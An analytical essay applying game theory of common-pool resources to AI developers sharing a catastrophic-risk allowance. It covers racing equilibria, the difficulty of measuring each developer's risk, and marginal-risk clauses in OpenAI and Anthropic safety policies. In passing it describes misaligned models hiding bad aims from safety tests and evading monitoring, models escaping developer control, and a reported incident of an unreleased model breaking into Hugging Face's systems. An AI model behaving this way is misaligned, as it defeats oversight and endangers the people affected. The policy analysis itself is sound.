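Besides drawing early, a user can influence its rivals by investing. Harstad and Liski prove that any visible investment made beforehand has this effect if it changes how much the investor will later want to draw. Users invest too little in substitutes for the resource, because a user with a good substitute will draw less and its rivals will take advantage. They invest too much in complements, which make the resource more valuable to them. Harstad and Liski's examples are windmills, which replace fossil fuel, and drilling technology and fishing boats, which help people extract more.

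No published paper appears to apply this result to AI developers. The natural way to apply it is to treat safety research as a substitute for risk, and compute (the chips and computing time a developer can use) as a complement to risk.

Suppose two developers, A and B, make one round of draws, again with logarithmic benefits and a logarithmic value for the remainder, and safety research lets A get some benefits without the risk they used to require. For every 3 basis points of risk that the research makes unnecessary, A draws 2 fewer and B draws 1 more, so only 1 extra basis point stays in the pool. B's reaction cuts A's return on the research by a third. With five developers, research that replaces 6 basis points leads A to draw 5 fewer and its rivals to draw 4 more in total, and their reaction cuts A's return by two-thirds.

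By the same arithmetic, A has a reason to share its research. If B can use the results as fully as A does, B draws less too. If the research replaces 3 basis points for each developer, each draws 1 basis point less, and A's return is twice what it would be if A kept the results secret. This ignores competition for customers, which could easily outweigh the gain if safer systems sell better.

A more serious weakness of the translation is that a lot of safety research makes each release safer by some percentage rather than replacing a fixed amount of risk. If the risk of every release is halved, a basis point of risk covers twice as many releases, and more compute can have a similar effect by getting more out of each basis point. How much the developer then draws depends on η. When η is 1, it draws the same amount. Below 1 it draws more, so this kind of safety research is a complement and developers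 have a strategic reason to overinvest in it. Above 1 they have a reason to underinvest, and the same goes for compute.

The result supports the familiar complaint about too little safety and too much compute only if safety research replaces risk outright and compute makes additional risk more attractive. Developers may neglect safety for other reasons, but this model doesn't establish them.

Rivals also have to see an investment for it to influence them. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in observing a first move can remove the advantage of moving first. A rival who expects an ordinary move will dismiss signs of an unusual one as error, so there is little point in making an unusual move. Data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can only guess how much effort a company puts into safety. The strategic reason to overbuild compute is therefore probably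 stronger than the one to skimp on safety. Early draws on the risk allowance are somewhere in between. In the running example, everyone knows exactly how much of the allowance remains, but nobody can yet measure AI risk that well.

### Equilibria with more restraint

Rivals who watch the stock can underuse it. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied games like the fish war and found a Markov perfect equilibrium in which the users take too little. Akao and Sorger (2012) explain that the stock in this case settles above the level that would be best for the users jointly. Dutta and Sundaram prove that every such equilibrium still gives the users less than the best achievable payoffs.

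Restraint is possible because a rule that depends only on the stock can include a threat. For example, each country might fish lightly while the stock is above some level and heavily once it drops below, without anyone needing to remember who caused the drop. In *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, Jaakkola and Wagener (2026) work out all the symmetric equilibria of this sort in a standard model of climate policy. Earlier work had concentrated on the equilibrium in which emissions are a linear function of the carbon stock. In their calibrated example, the best equilibria close 50% to 100% of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and the optimum. They conclude that climate negotiators should see their task as agreeing on a good equilibrium.

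Sorger found infinitely many fishery equilibria with slower depletion, and these also rely on a sudden change in behaviour. Everyone fishes at full capacity while the stock is above the planner's long-run level and cuts back sharply when it reaches that level. The published version of Sorger's paper adds that the users' payoffs can also come close to the best achievable. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of people drawing on a renewable stock also settled at several different levels, and simple rules of thumb left about as much of the stock as the best equilibrium did.

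All of these resources recover. Sorger's condition requires the stock, at the planner's long-run level, to grow each year by more than n times the discount rate. For five developers with the discount factor in the running example, the stock would have to grow by about 26% a year, but an allowance that is never refilled doesn't grow at all. A fixed yearly top-up wouldn't help, because it gives the planner no reason to keep a stock. Sorger's limit on η also rules out logarithmic benefits.

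Permanent underuse fails for a simpler reason. Unlike a fish stock, which can stay steady if fishers catch only what regrows, the allowance stays steady only if developers use none of it. Any one developer would do better by using some, even if the others then rushed to use up the rest.

Temporary restraint remains possible, but without regrowth, a developer can evade a threat that depends only on the balance. Suppose two developers follow the planner's path, each drawing 2.5 basis points in the first year so that 95 remain. The plan calls for 90.25 to remain a year later. A could instead draw 7.25 in the first year, which together with B's 2.5 would bring the balance to 90.25 a year early. Because B's rule depends only on the balance, B would treat this as normal progress and carry on as planned. With logarithmic benefits, A's immediate gain of 1.06 slightly exceeds the discounted loss of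 0.97 from making all its later draws 5% smaller. The incentive to do this is greater with five developers. Therefore, no rule based only on the balance can keep the rivals on the planner's path.

Some of the other equilibria may be better than the race at constant fractions. Long reports that, under somewhat different assumptions about how users react to each other, McMillan and Sinn found infinitely many equilibria for an exhaustible common pool, most of which involved excessive extraction. Developers who want to do better would need to track how much each of them has drawn.

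## Whether the threat of shared ruin restrains developers

In the fish war, a country that overfishes can only end up with fewer fish. A developer that takes more risk may also cause the catastrophe and lose its whole future, along with everyone else's. This gives it a reason for restraint that fishers don't have and that the models so far don't include.

Under an enforced cap of 1%, leaving out a developer's own loss from a catastrophe makes little difference. A developer with a discount factor of 0.95 values its future at about 20 times a year's benefits, so each basis point of risk carries an expected loss of 0.2% of a year's benefits. In the running example, each of five rivals draws 4.2 basis points in the first year. If those draws produce all of a developer's benefits that year, each basis point brings in about 24% of them, more than a hundred times the expected loss. The people who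 run the company might die too, but this would change the decision only if they valued their own survival at around a hundred times the company's future profits.

The threat of shared ruin could matter much more where nobody enforces a cap and the risk of catastrophe is in the tens of percent. Economists published several models of that situation in 2025 and 2026, and their models differ on whether fear of ruin restrains developers.

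### Racing, or keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard can grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

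Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β. (In this section, α and β do not refer to fish growth or the discount factor.) If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If both develop only as fast as safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no risk.

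The simplest case has a constant hazard h above the threshold and a discount rate r. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) and racing forever is worth 1/(r + h − (α − β)). Pacing is therefore better for both firms when h is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

Slowing down is less attractive to a firm that does it alone. If the leading firm drops to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress still hurts it as much as before, and it escapes the hazard only until the rival overtakes it. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only when h is above (1 − g)α.

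Fudenberg and Koh prove that the same two cutoffs apply when the hazard grows with distance from safety. They replace h with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing hazard. Below the lower cutoff, racing is a Markov perfect equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not, because either firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but always racing is not.

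In their example α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard, 0.9, lies between them. One firm starts on the safety threshold with a small lead. If its rival always races, racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader for each unit of its starting profit, while pacing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396. Pacing keeps the firm safer for a short period, but it loses its lead and ends up about 1.5% worse off.

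If the rival also starts pacing once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown is worth 0.370, or 7% more than racing. Two firms that start level and pace from the beginning get 0.4 each. Neither firm needs to be altruistic to prefer this outcome, but each needs to expect the other to pace too.

Some heads of AI companies describe their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion model, opens with an interview at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. These remarks fit the region between the cutoffs, but so does continued racing, which is also an equilibrium there.

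### How large the hazard has to be

The example's unit of time is arbitrary, so all its rates can be scaled down to make the discount rate 5% a year. The cutoffs are then about 0.8% and 1.7% a year, and the effective hazard is 1.5% a year. A constant hazard of 1.5% a year would use up the running example's 1% allowance in eight months. The planner draws only 0.05% in the first year, far below the lower cutoff. On these figures, risks that fit inside the allowance are much too small to make the firms slow down voluntarily, so fear of ruin cannot replace an enforced cap.

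The scaled example also assumes slow profit growth for an AI company. Suppose instead that racing adds 50% a year to a firm's profits and its rival's racing takes away 47%. With g still at 1/2, pacing becomes possible once the effective hazard reaches 1.5% a year, but racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 25%. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the more danger both may tolerate while each waits for the other to slow down.

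Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Patience matters because a race becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect when pacing or racing is an equilibrium. When the hazard grows in proportion to how far firms are ahead of safety, racing may remain an equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as racing firms do, because the gap and the danger then grow slowly.

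Firms in this model can restrain themselves permanently because the safety threshold keeps rising, so those that pace themselves can keep developing forever without taking any risk. The rising threshold makes the resource renewable, like a fish stock, whereas the risk allowance is fixed.

Restraint breaks down if safety is too far behind. The danger continues during a pause, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level with each other pause if they are slightly above the threshold. Beyond a certain distance above it, they race, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while staying exposed for too long.

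The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. If firms fund safety research with revenue from new AI models, or need advanced AI models to do it, a slowdown would also delay safety improvements and provide less protection than the model implies.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. The first to deploy, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability p the system is safe and worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − p the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The payoffs are

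leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same for both. A player who would rather lead than follow therefore compares only what is left, and leading is better when V is above

I/((1 − 2S)p)

D has dropped out. However terrible the catastrophe, the follower suffers it as much as the leader does, so following offers no protection.

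Tan's planner adds the two payoffs together and deploys only when the sum is positive. The planner's threshold is

(I + 2(1 − p)D)/p

with a 2 because the catastrophe hits both players. A single actor with no rival would count its own loss once and deploy above (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

Suppose I is 10, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The table shows how valuable AGI must be before each of them deploys it.

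| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Either of two rivals | Single actor | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 1,122 | 2,233 |

Tan calls the range between the rivals' threshold and the single actor's the "suicide region", because a player that deploys there expects to end up worse off. The region widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse. In Tan's account of a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. Tan assumes that the side that holds its fire survives, so only the side that strikes first bears the loss.

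Even the planner's threshold is probably too low, because the planner counts only the two players' losses. It also deploys as soon as the total payoff turns positive, but in Tan's model p rises with time spent on safety research, so a patient planner might do better by waiting.

D cancels out only if both systems are equally likely to be safe. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, D gives it a reason to hurry. With a loss of 1,000, a player that thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 89% gains an expected 10 from deploying first. That covers the investment cost, so the player will deploy an AGI of any value. In Tan's model, the people most worried about catastrophe may have the most reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors. A player that thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to hold back.

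### What each player expects the other to do

Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the case where nobody deploys. With a loss of 1,000 and an AGI worth 50, which is well inside the suicide region, the leader's expected payoff is −65 and the follower's is −100. If neither deploys, both get 0. A player confident that its rival would wait would therefore wait too, so the threat of catastrophe does deter players who trust each other to wait.

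*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, includes that case. In its model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one has a less than even chance, x, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk.

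A country that accelerates while its rival holds back has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is more than c, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is less than c, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. For example, if A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.25 and c is 30, the expected gain is 20, which is less than c, so both outcomes are equilibria.

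| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 20 whatever the catastrophe's cost c, because the country bears that cost either way (Tan's cancellation). When the rival holds back, the country bears the cost only if it accelerates, so holding back is better by 10, and would be better still if the catastrophe were worse.

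The two papers therefore agree on the arithmetic but make different assumptions about what the rival will do. Tan replies that the RAND study describes countries that have yet to start racing, whereas in a race already under way each side should assume the other will accelerate. That may be an accurate reading of current politics, but it is a premise of the model, so it is not evidence that restraint is impossible. The RAND game also has a convenient premise, that one country's acceleration creates all of the danger and a second country's adds none. If the second added to the danger, a country would have some reason to hold back even against a rival that had already accelerated.

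### More developers

With more than two developers, each has a smaller chance of the prize but would still suffer the whole catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom". When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes into speed and the risk of doom rises.

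They also find a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from AGI. Above it, firms race even though they expect to lose. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let the prize be worth 100, the chance of catastrophe 10% and the loss to each firm 300. A single firm expects to gain 90 from the prize and lose 30 from catastrophe, for a net gain of 60. With two firms the net gain is 15 each, with three it is zero, and with five each firm expects to lose 12. A firm that dropped out while the other four carried on would expect to lose 30, so it stays in. (This holds the danger constant. In the paper the danger rises with the number of firms.)

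Dziuda gave the same reasoning in an interview published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). She said a firm might as well compete and hope to win, since a catastrophe would hit it even if it stayed out. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita added that companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, because shared rules relieve them of the pressure to cut corners.

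In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a few well-funded firms may be safer than a few poorly funded ones because they can afford to spend on safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small industry.

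Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the excess speed comes from labs competing for the prize and how much from their ignoring each other's losses. His scenario covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. He takes several figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three labs race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable.

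| | Share of compute | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Delay helps in this scenario because safety knowledge builds up over time. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Under a common rule, the labs would accept that month even if it reduced the danger by only a thirtieth as much, because they lose almost nothing by waiting except a discount of 0.25%. A lab that ignores its rivals' losses would need three times as large a reduction in danger as labs under the common rule. The rest of its reluctance arises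 because a month's delay also worsens its odds of winning.

Removing the contest for the prize cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, close to the 6% under the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the difference if each lab first takes full account of the hazard it creates, because that change alone lowers the chance to 33% while the contest continues. Averaging over the two orders, Gan attributes about 65% of the difference to the contest. He set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce a race at the assumed speed, so his figures show the strength such a race would require and don't measure the strength of the actual contest.

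The near-standstill under the common rule is also somewhat doubtful. Labs in Gan's model get no value from serving customers during the period, so the model understates what they would lose by delaying. A real company that stopped improving its models for almost six years would give up a great deal of revenue.

Gan finds that extra labs make each existing lab race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same. If every new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk rises in all his calculations for one to five labs. Under an enforced cap, extra developers would only use up the allowance faster.

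A single cautious developer may have some influence on the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can benefit by credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its competitors then slow down too. Gan finds this effect less dependable. When one of two labs slows slightly, the other does too. With three or more labs, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and in his main scenario a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

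### Why the models disagree

The models differ most visibly in the size of the prize. In Tan's model the follower gets little or nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's both firms keep earning profits until a catastrophe occurs, so each has something to protect. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. In Gan's figures, likewise, halving the effect of a head start on who wins lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

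Even if the rivals share the prize, the size of the catastrophe does not affect Tan's comparison. If the follower gets 30% of the value, the rivals' threshold in the example rises from 11 to 28, but it stays at 28 whether each player would lose 100 or 10,000 in the catastrophe. Winner-takes-all prizes make developers race sooner, but they don't explain why the size of the catastrophe has no effect.

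The number of decisions matters more. In Tan's model, the game ends once one player deploys, so restraint can never lead to anything better. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and change speed at any moment, so one firm's slowdown can lead to lasting safety between the two cutoffs. AI companies currently release one system after another and earn money from each, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. If they came to believe that the next system would settle the race, their situation would be more like the one in Tan's model. Firms that had kept pace with each other for years could then start racing just when the systems were most dangerous.

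The most important factor is whether a developer lowers the total risk by slowing down. In Tan's comparison it doesn't, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Suppose instead that a developer's restraint gave its rival time for more testing, which raised the rival's chance of safety from 90% to 92%. Even this small increase would make the threshold for deploying first depend on the size of the loss. The threshold would rise from 11 to 33 with a loss of 1,000, and to 233 with a loss of 10,000.

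*Racing to Ruin* makes the most favourable assumptions. In its model, the hazard comes only from developing new capabilities, so it ends once both firms stop for good, and each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Once the hazard is high enough, a firm left racing alone would rather stop too. Either firm can therefore stop knowing that the other will follow, which puts a definite limit on the race. With the profits from the earlier example, where α is 2 and β is 1, both firms stop when the hazard reaches 2, although they would do best to stop together at 1. Being able to see each other stop thus guarantees that the race ends, but the firms still go too far. The guarantee is weaker when a firm learns late that its rival has stopped.

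At the other extreme, slowing down may not help. In Gan's model, if nobody learns anything about safety during a delay, the delay only prolongs the time people live with dangerous systems, and even labs under a common rule would choose full speed.

Models also differ on the risk from a developer that is behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, since only the leader's capability creates danger and catching up adds none. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. When the rivalry is moderate, the state that is behind holds back unless it catches up. A follower's risky release uses up a shared allowance just as a leader's does. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that only the leader's capability creates danger, such an allowance would attribute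 to followers risk they don't add.

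## Measuring each developer's draw and the appeal to marginal risk

To enforce a shared allowance, a regulator would need to estimate, for each developer every year, the probability that the systems it trained or released that year cause a catastrophe. In the running example, the planner gives each of five developers 1 basis point of risk in the first year, or one chance in 10,000. In the race, each takes 4.2 basis points. The regulator's estimates would have to be precise enough to distinguish between those two levels of risk.

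People are bad at judging probabilities this small. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, Harrison and North (1973) examined how NASA estimated the chance that a spacecraft would contaminate Mars with microbes from Earth. They doubted that even scientists could directly assess a probability of one in 10,000. Below about one in 100, people struggle to think of familiar events that are equally unlikely. If an expert puts one event at one in 10,000 and another at one in a million, we can safely conclude only that both are unlikely and that the first is more likely.

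Their remedy is to split a rare event into the steps it requires and estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. For a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer didn't intend, the steps might be that training produces such aims, the model acts on them, monitoring misses it, and nobody can undo the damage. If each step has a one in ten chance, the draw is 1 basis point, but if the true chance is two in ten, the draw is 16 basis points.

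The model behind the numbers may also be wrong. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model, and suggests that 1% may have been more realistic. An early hydrogen bomb later exploded with two and a half times the calculated force. The atomic bomb test would have used 0.03 of the example's 100 basis points if the risk was three in a million, and all 100 if it was 1%.

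### Who estimates the risk today

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the catastrophic risks of its models every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rates these risks in words. Expected harm from known misalignment is "low", for example, and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

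These ratings may be honest summaries of what anyone knows, but a regulator can't subtract "low" from 100 basis points. The change since February could be a rise from 1 basis point to 2, or from 1 to 50. The ratings also don't show whether five developers rated "low" would together stay under 1%.

Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's verdicts while disputing the reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk that a model might automate research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed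 that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If experts with access to private data can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, they are unlikely to agree on differences in risk of a single basis point.

The terms of access vary too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR had far more data for the November review, though Anthropic could still redact non-public information. A regulator charging developers for their draws could hardly let them veto publication or redact information.

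METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, is the nearest thing to a joint measurement. It covers only misalignment risks from the AI agents that the four companies use internally, and an allowance would have to count other risks too.

Estimates of the total danger look much further apart. Evan Hubinger puts it at more than 10% within a decade, while his employer calls it "low". Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also considers current risks low. His 10% refers to future AI without proper safeguards. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk would be about 105 basis points a year, more than the example's whole allowance. If most of the risk falls in the later years, this year's draw could be tiny. A regulator therefore can't calculate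 a yearly draw from a ten-year forecast without knowing how the risk is spread over those years.

Even a settled estimate of a developer's draw can be wrong. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were not running on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. If a regulator had calculated Anthropic's draw assuming the filters were working, it would have recorded too small a figure for most of a year, and rivals would have planned around an overestimate of the remaining allowance.

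Experience after a release also complicates measuring a developer's draw. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is good evidence about the next release, but it should not restore the share of the allowance that the last one used. Every release before the first catastrophe turns out to be harmless, so if harmless releases restored their share, the allowance would never shrink.

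### When failures are linked

Suppose the regulator did have a good estimate for each developer. For two developers, A and B, the total is

A's risk + B's risk − the chance that both would cause a catastrophe

If two developers each carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe from independent causes, the chance that both cause one is only 0.0025%, so together they use almost exactly 1 percentage point of the shared risk allowance. If the risk comes from a shared flaw that would make both fail or neither, the chance that both fail is the full 0.5%, so together they use 0.5 percentage points.

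Harrison and North studied this problem for microbes on a single spacecraft, so applying their reasoning to AI developers is an analogy. NASA's method multiplied each microbe's chance of taking hold by the expected number released. If that chance is one in 10,000, a thousand microbes carry a risk of about 10%. But much of the uncertainty about whether any one microbe would take hold came from ignorance of Mars itself. If Mars is either too hostile for any of them or hospitable to all of them, a thousand microbes are no more dangerous than one, and the risk stays at 0.01%. Harrison and North thought the truth was between these two cases. In their illustration, the risk rises with the number of microbes but levels off at 1%, the chance that life from Earth can spread on Mars at all.

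They made the same point with a thumbtack that three people each think has an even chance of landing heads. The first person knows the tack is fair and puts the chance of ten heads in a row at less than one in a thousand. The second is certain it always lands the same way, but doesn't know which way, and says one in two. The third has no idea of its bias and says about 9%. Similarly, a perfect estimate of each AI developer's risk would not show how those risks combine.

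AI developers also share some ignorance because they train similar models by similar methods. If those methods tend to produce models that hide bad aims from safety tests, all the developers may have the same problem. A stolen model or a broken filter is more likely to be one developer's failure. The table assumes each developer carries a 0.5% risk. In the middle row, 0.3 percentage points of that risk come from a flaw they all share and 0.2 from causes specific to each developer.

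| Link between failures | Total for two developers | Total for five developers | What each adds to the others' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Partly shared | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fully shared | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |

The partly shared case makes it hard to decide how much risk to charge to each developer. If the regulator charged two developers the full 0.5% each, its accounts would show 1% used instead of the true 0.7%. If it charged each developer only for the risk it added to the other's, the accounts would show 0.4% and leave out the risk from the shared flaw. Splitting the shared part equally gives 0.35% each and the correct total, but then a developer's charge depends on how many others there are, and the regulator has to know how large the shared part is.

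Harrison and North would handle this by modelling the common causes explicitly. They would first estimate the chance that Mars is hospitable, then each microbe's chances in each case. For AI, a regulator could first estimate the chance that standard safety tests miss a dangerous model, then each developer's risk if the tests miss one and if they don't.

They also noticed that the number of microbes a spacecraft releases and the danger from each may rise together. An unusually large release would suggest a crash, and a spacecraft that crashed has probably also missed its landing site and might have come down near water. A race between AI developers could have the same effect, because developers in a hurry release more systems and test each one less. Multiplying the number of releases by the average risk per release in calmer years would then underestimate the total risk.

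### Clauses that refer to rivals

Marginal risk is the risk a developer adds to what its rivals have already created, as in the last column of the table. Two leading developers now have rules that let them consider rivals' systems when deciding how much risk or protection is acceptable.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it handles severe risks. The company wrote that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew immediate criticism.

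In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 framework to a new model. By then the company was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic made a deeper change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 8, 2026 version states that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that Anthropic can't commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the industry.

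The new policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems look less risky given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe both the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must explicitly approve the report.

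Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its marginal contribution is small. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the company's reports are to assess both overall and marginal risk. A regulator would need both figures to track use of the shared risk allowance.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments call for restraint. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it does. But neither commitment applies if even one competitor at the frontier is careless. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

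A developer's measured contribution also depends on the baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies, quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's new model doesn't make a developer's own model look safer. Meta asked how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a threat, which could be read as counting rivals' models among the alternatives. If the baseline includes them, each release lowers the measured contribution of the next.

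### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Suppose a rival has published a model that anyone can download and that gives full instructions for making a pandemic weapon. A second model with the same knowledge adds almost no risk, because anyone who would misuse it can already use the first. The two models' risks overlap fully, so the second developer is right that holding back would protect nobody. American scientists made a similar argument in 1967 about Soviet Mars probes.

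The appeal to marginal risk depends on the word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition. If the rival could still withdraw its model, the second release would matter, because withdrawing the rival's model would then no longer remove the danger. Two developers can also each make the argument by pointing to the other. In the fully shared case, both can truthfully say that they add nothing to the other's risk, yet the world still carries a 0.5% risk that would disappear if both stopped.

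The argument fails when each release adds a danger of its own. If the worry is that a model will escape its developer's control, each new model is another chance for that to happen, however many others exist. If two developers each create an independent risk of 0.5%, the second uses another half of the example's allowance.

Between three and ten companies develop frontier AI, depending on how one counts. If their risks are equal and independent, each accounts for a large part of the total. For a total risk of 10%, each of three developers would contribute about 3.5% and each of ten about 1%, so even one of the ten would use up the example's entire allowance. Dividing an unacceptable industry-wide risk among three or even ten companies doesn't make each company's share acceptable.

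Linked failures weaken this objection because each developer then adds less than an equal share. Very large risks also weaken it, but they suggest that marginal risk is a poor test. If three developers each run an independent 1% risk, the third adds 0.98 percentage points to the total. If each runs a 90% risk, the first two already bring the total to 99%, so the third adds only 0.9 points. By marginal risk alone, the third developer looks slightly better in the second case, even though disaster is almost certain there.

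Developers can also pass a marginal test by spreading the added risk over many small releases. If five companies each release four systems a year, and each system adds 0.1% to the existing risk, no single release looks alarming. Together, the 20 releases add about 2% in a year, twice the example's allowance.

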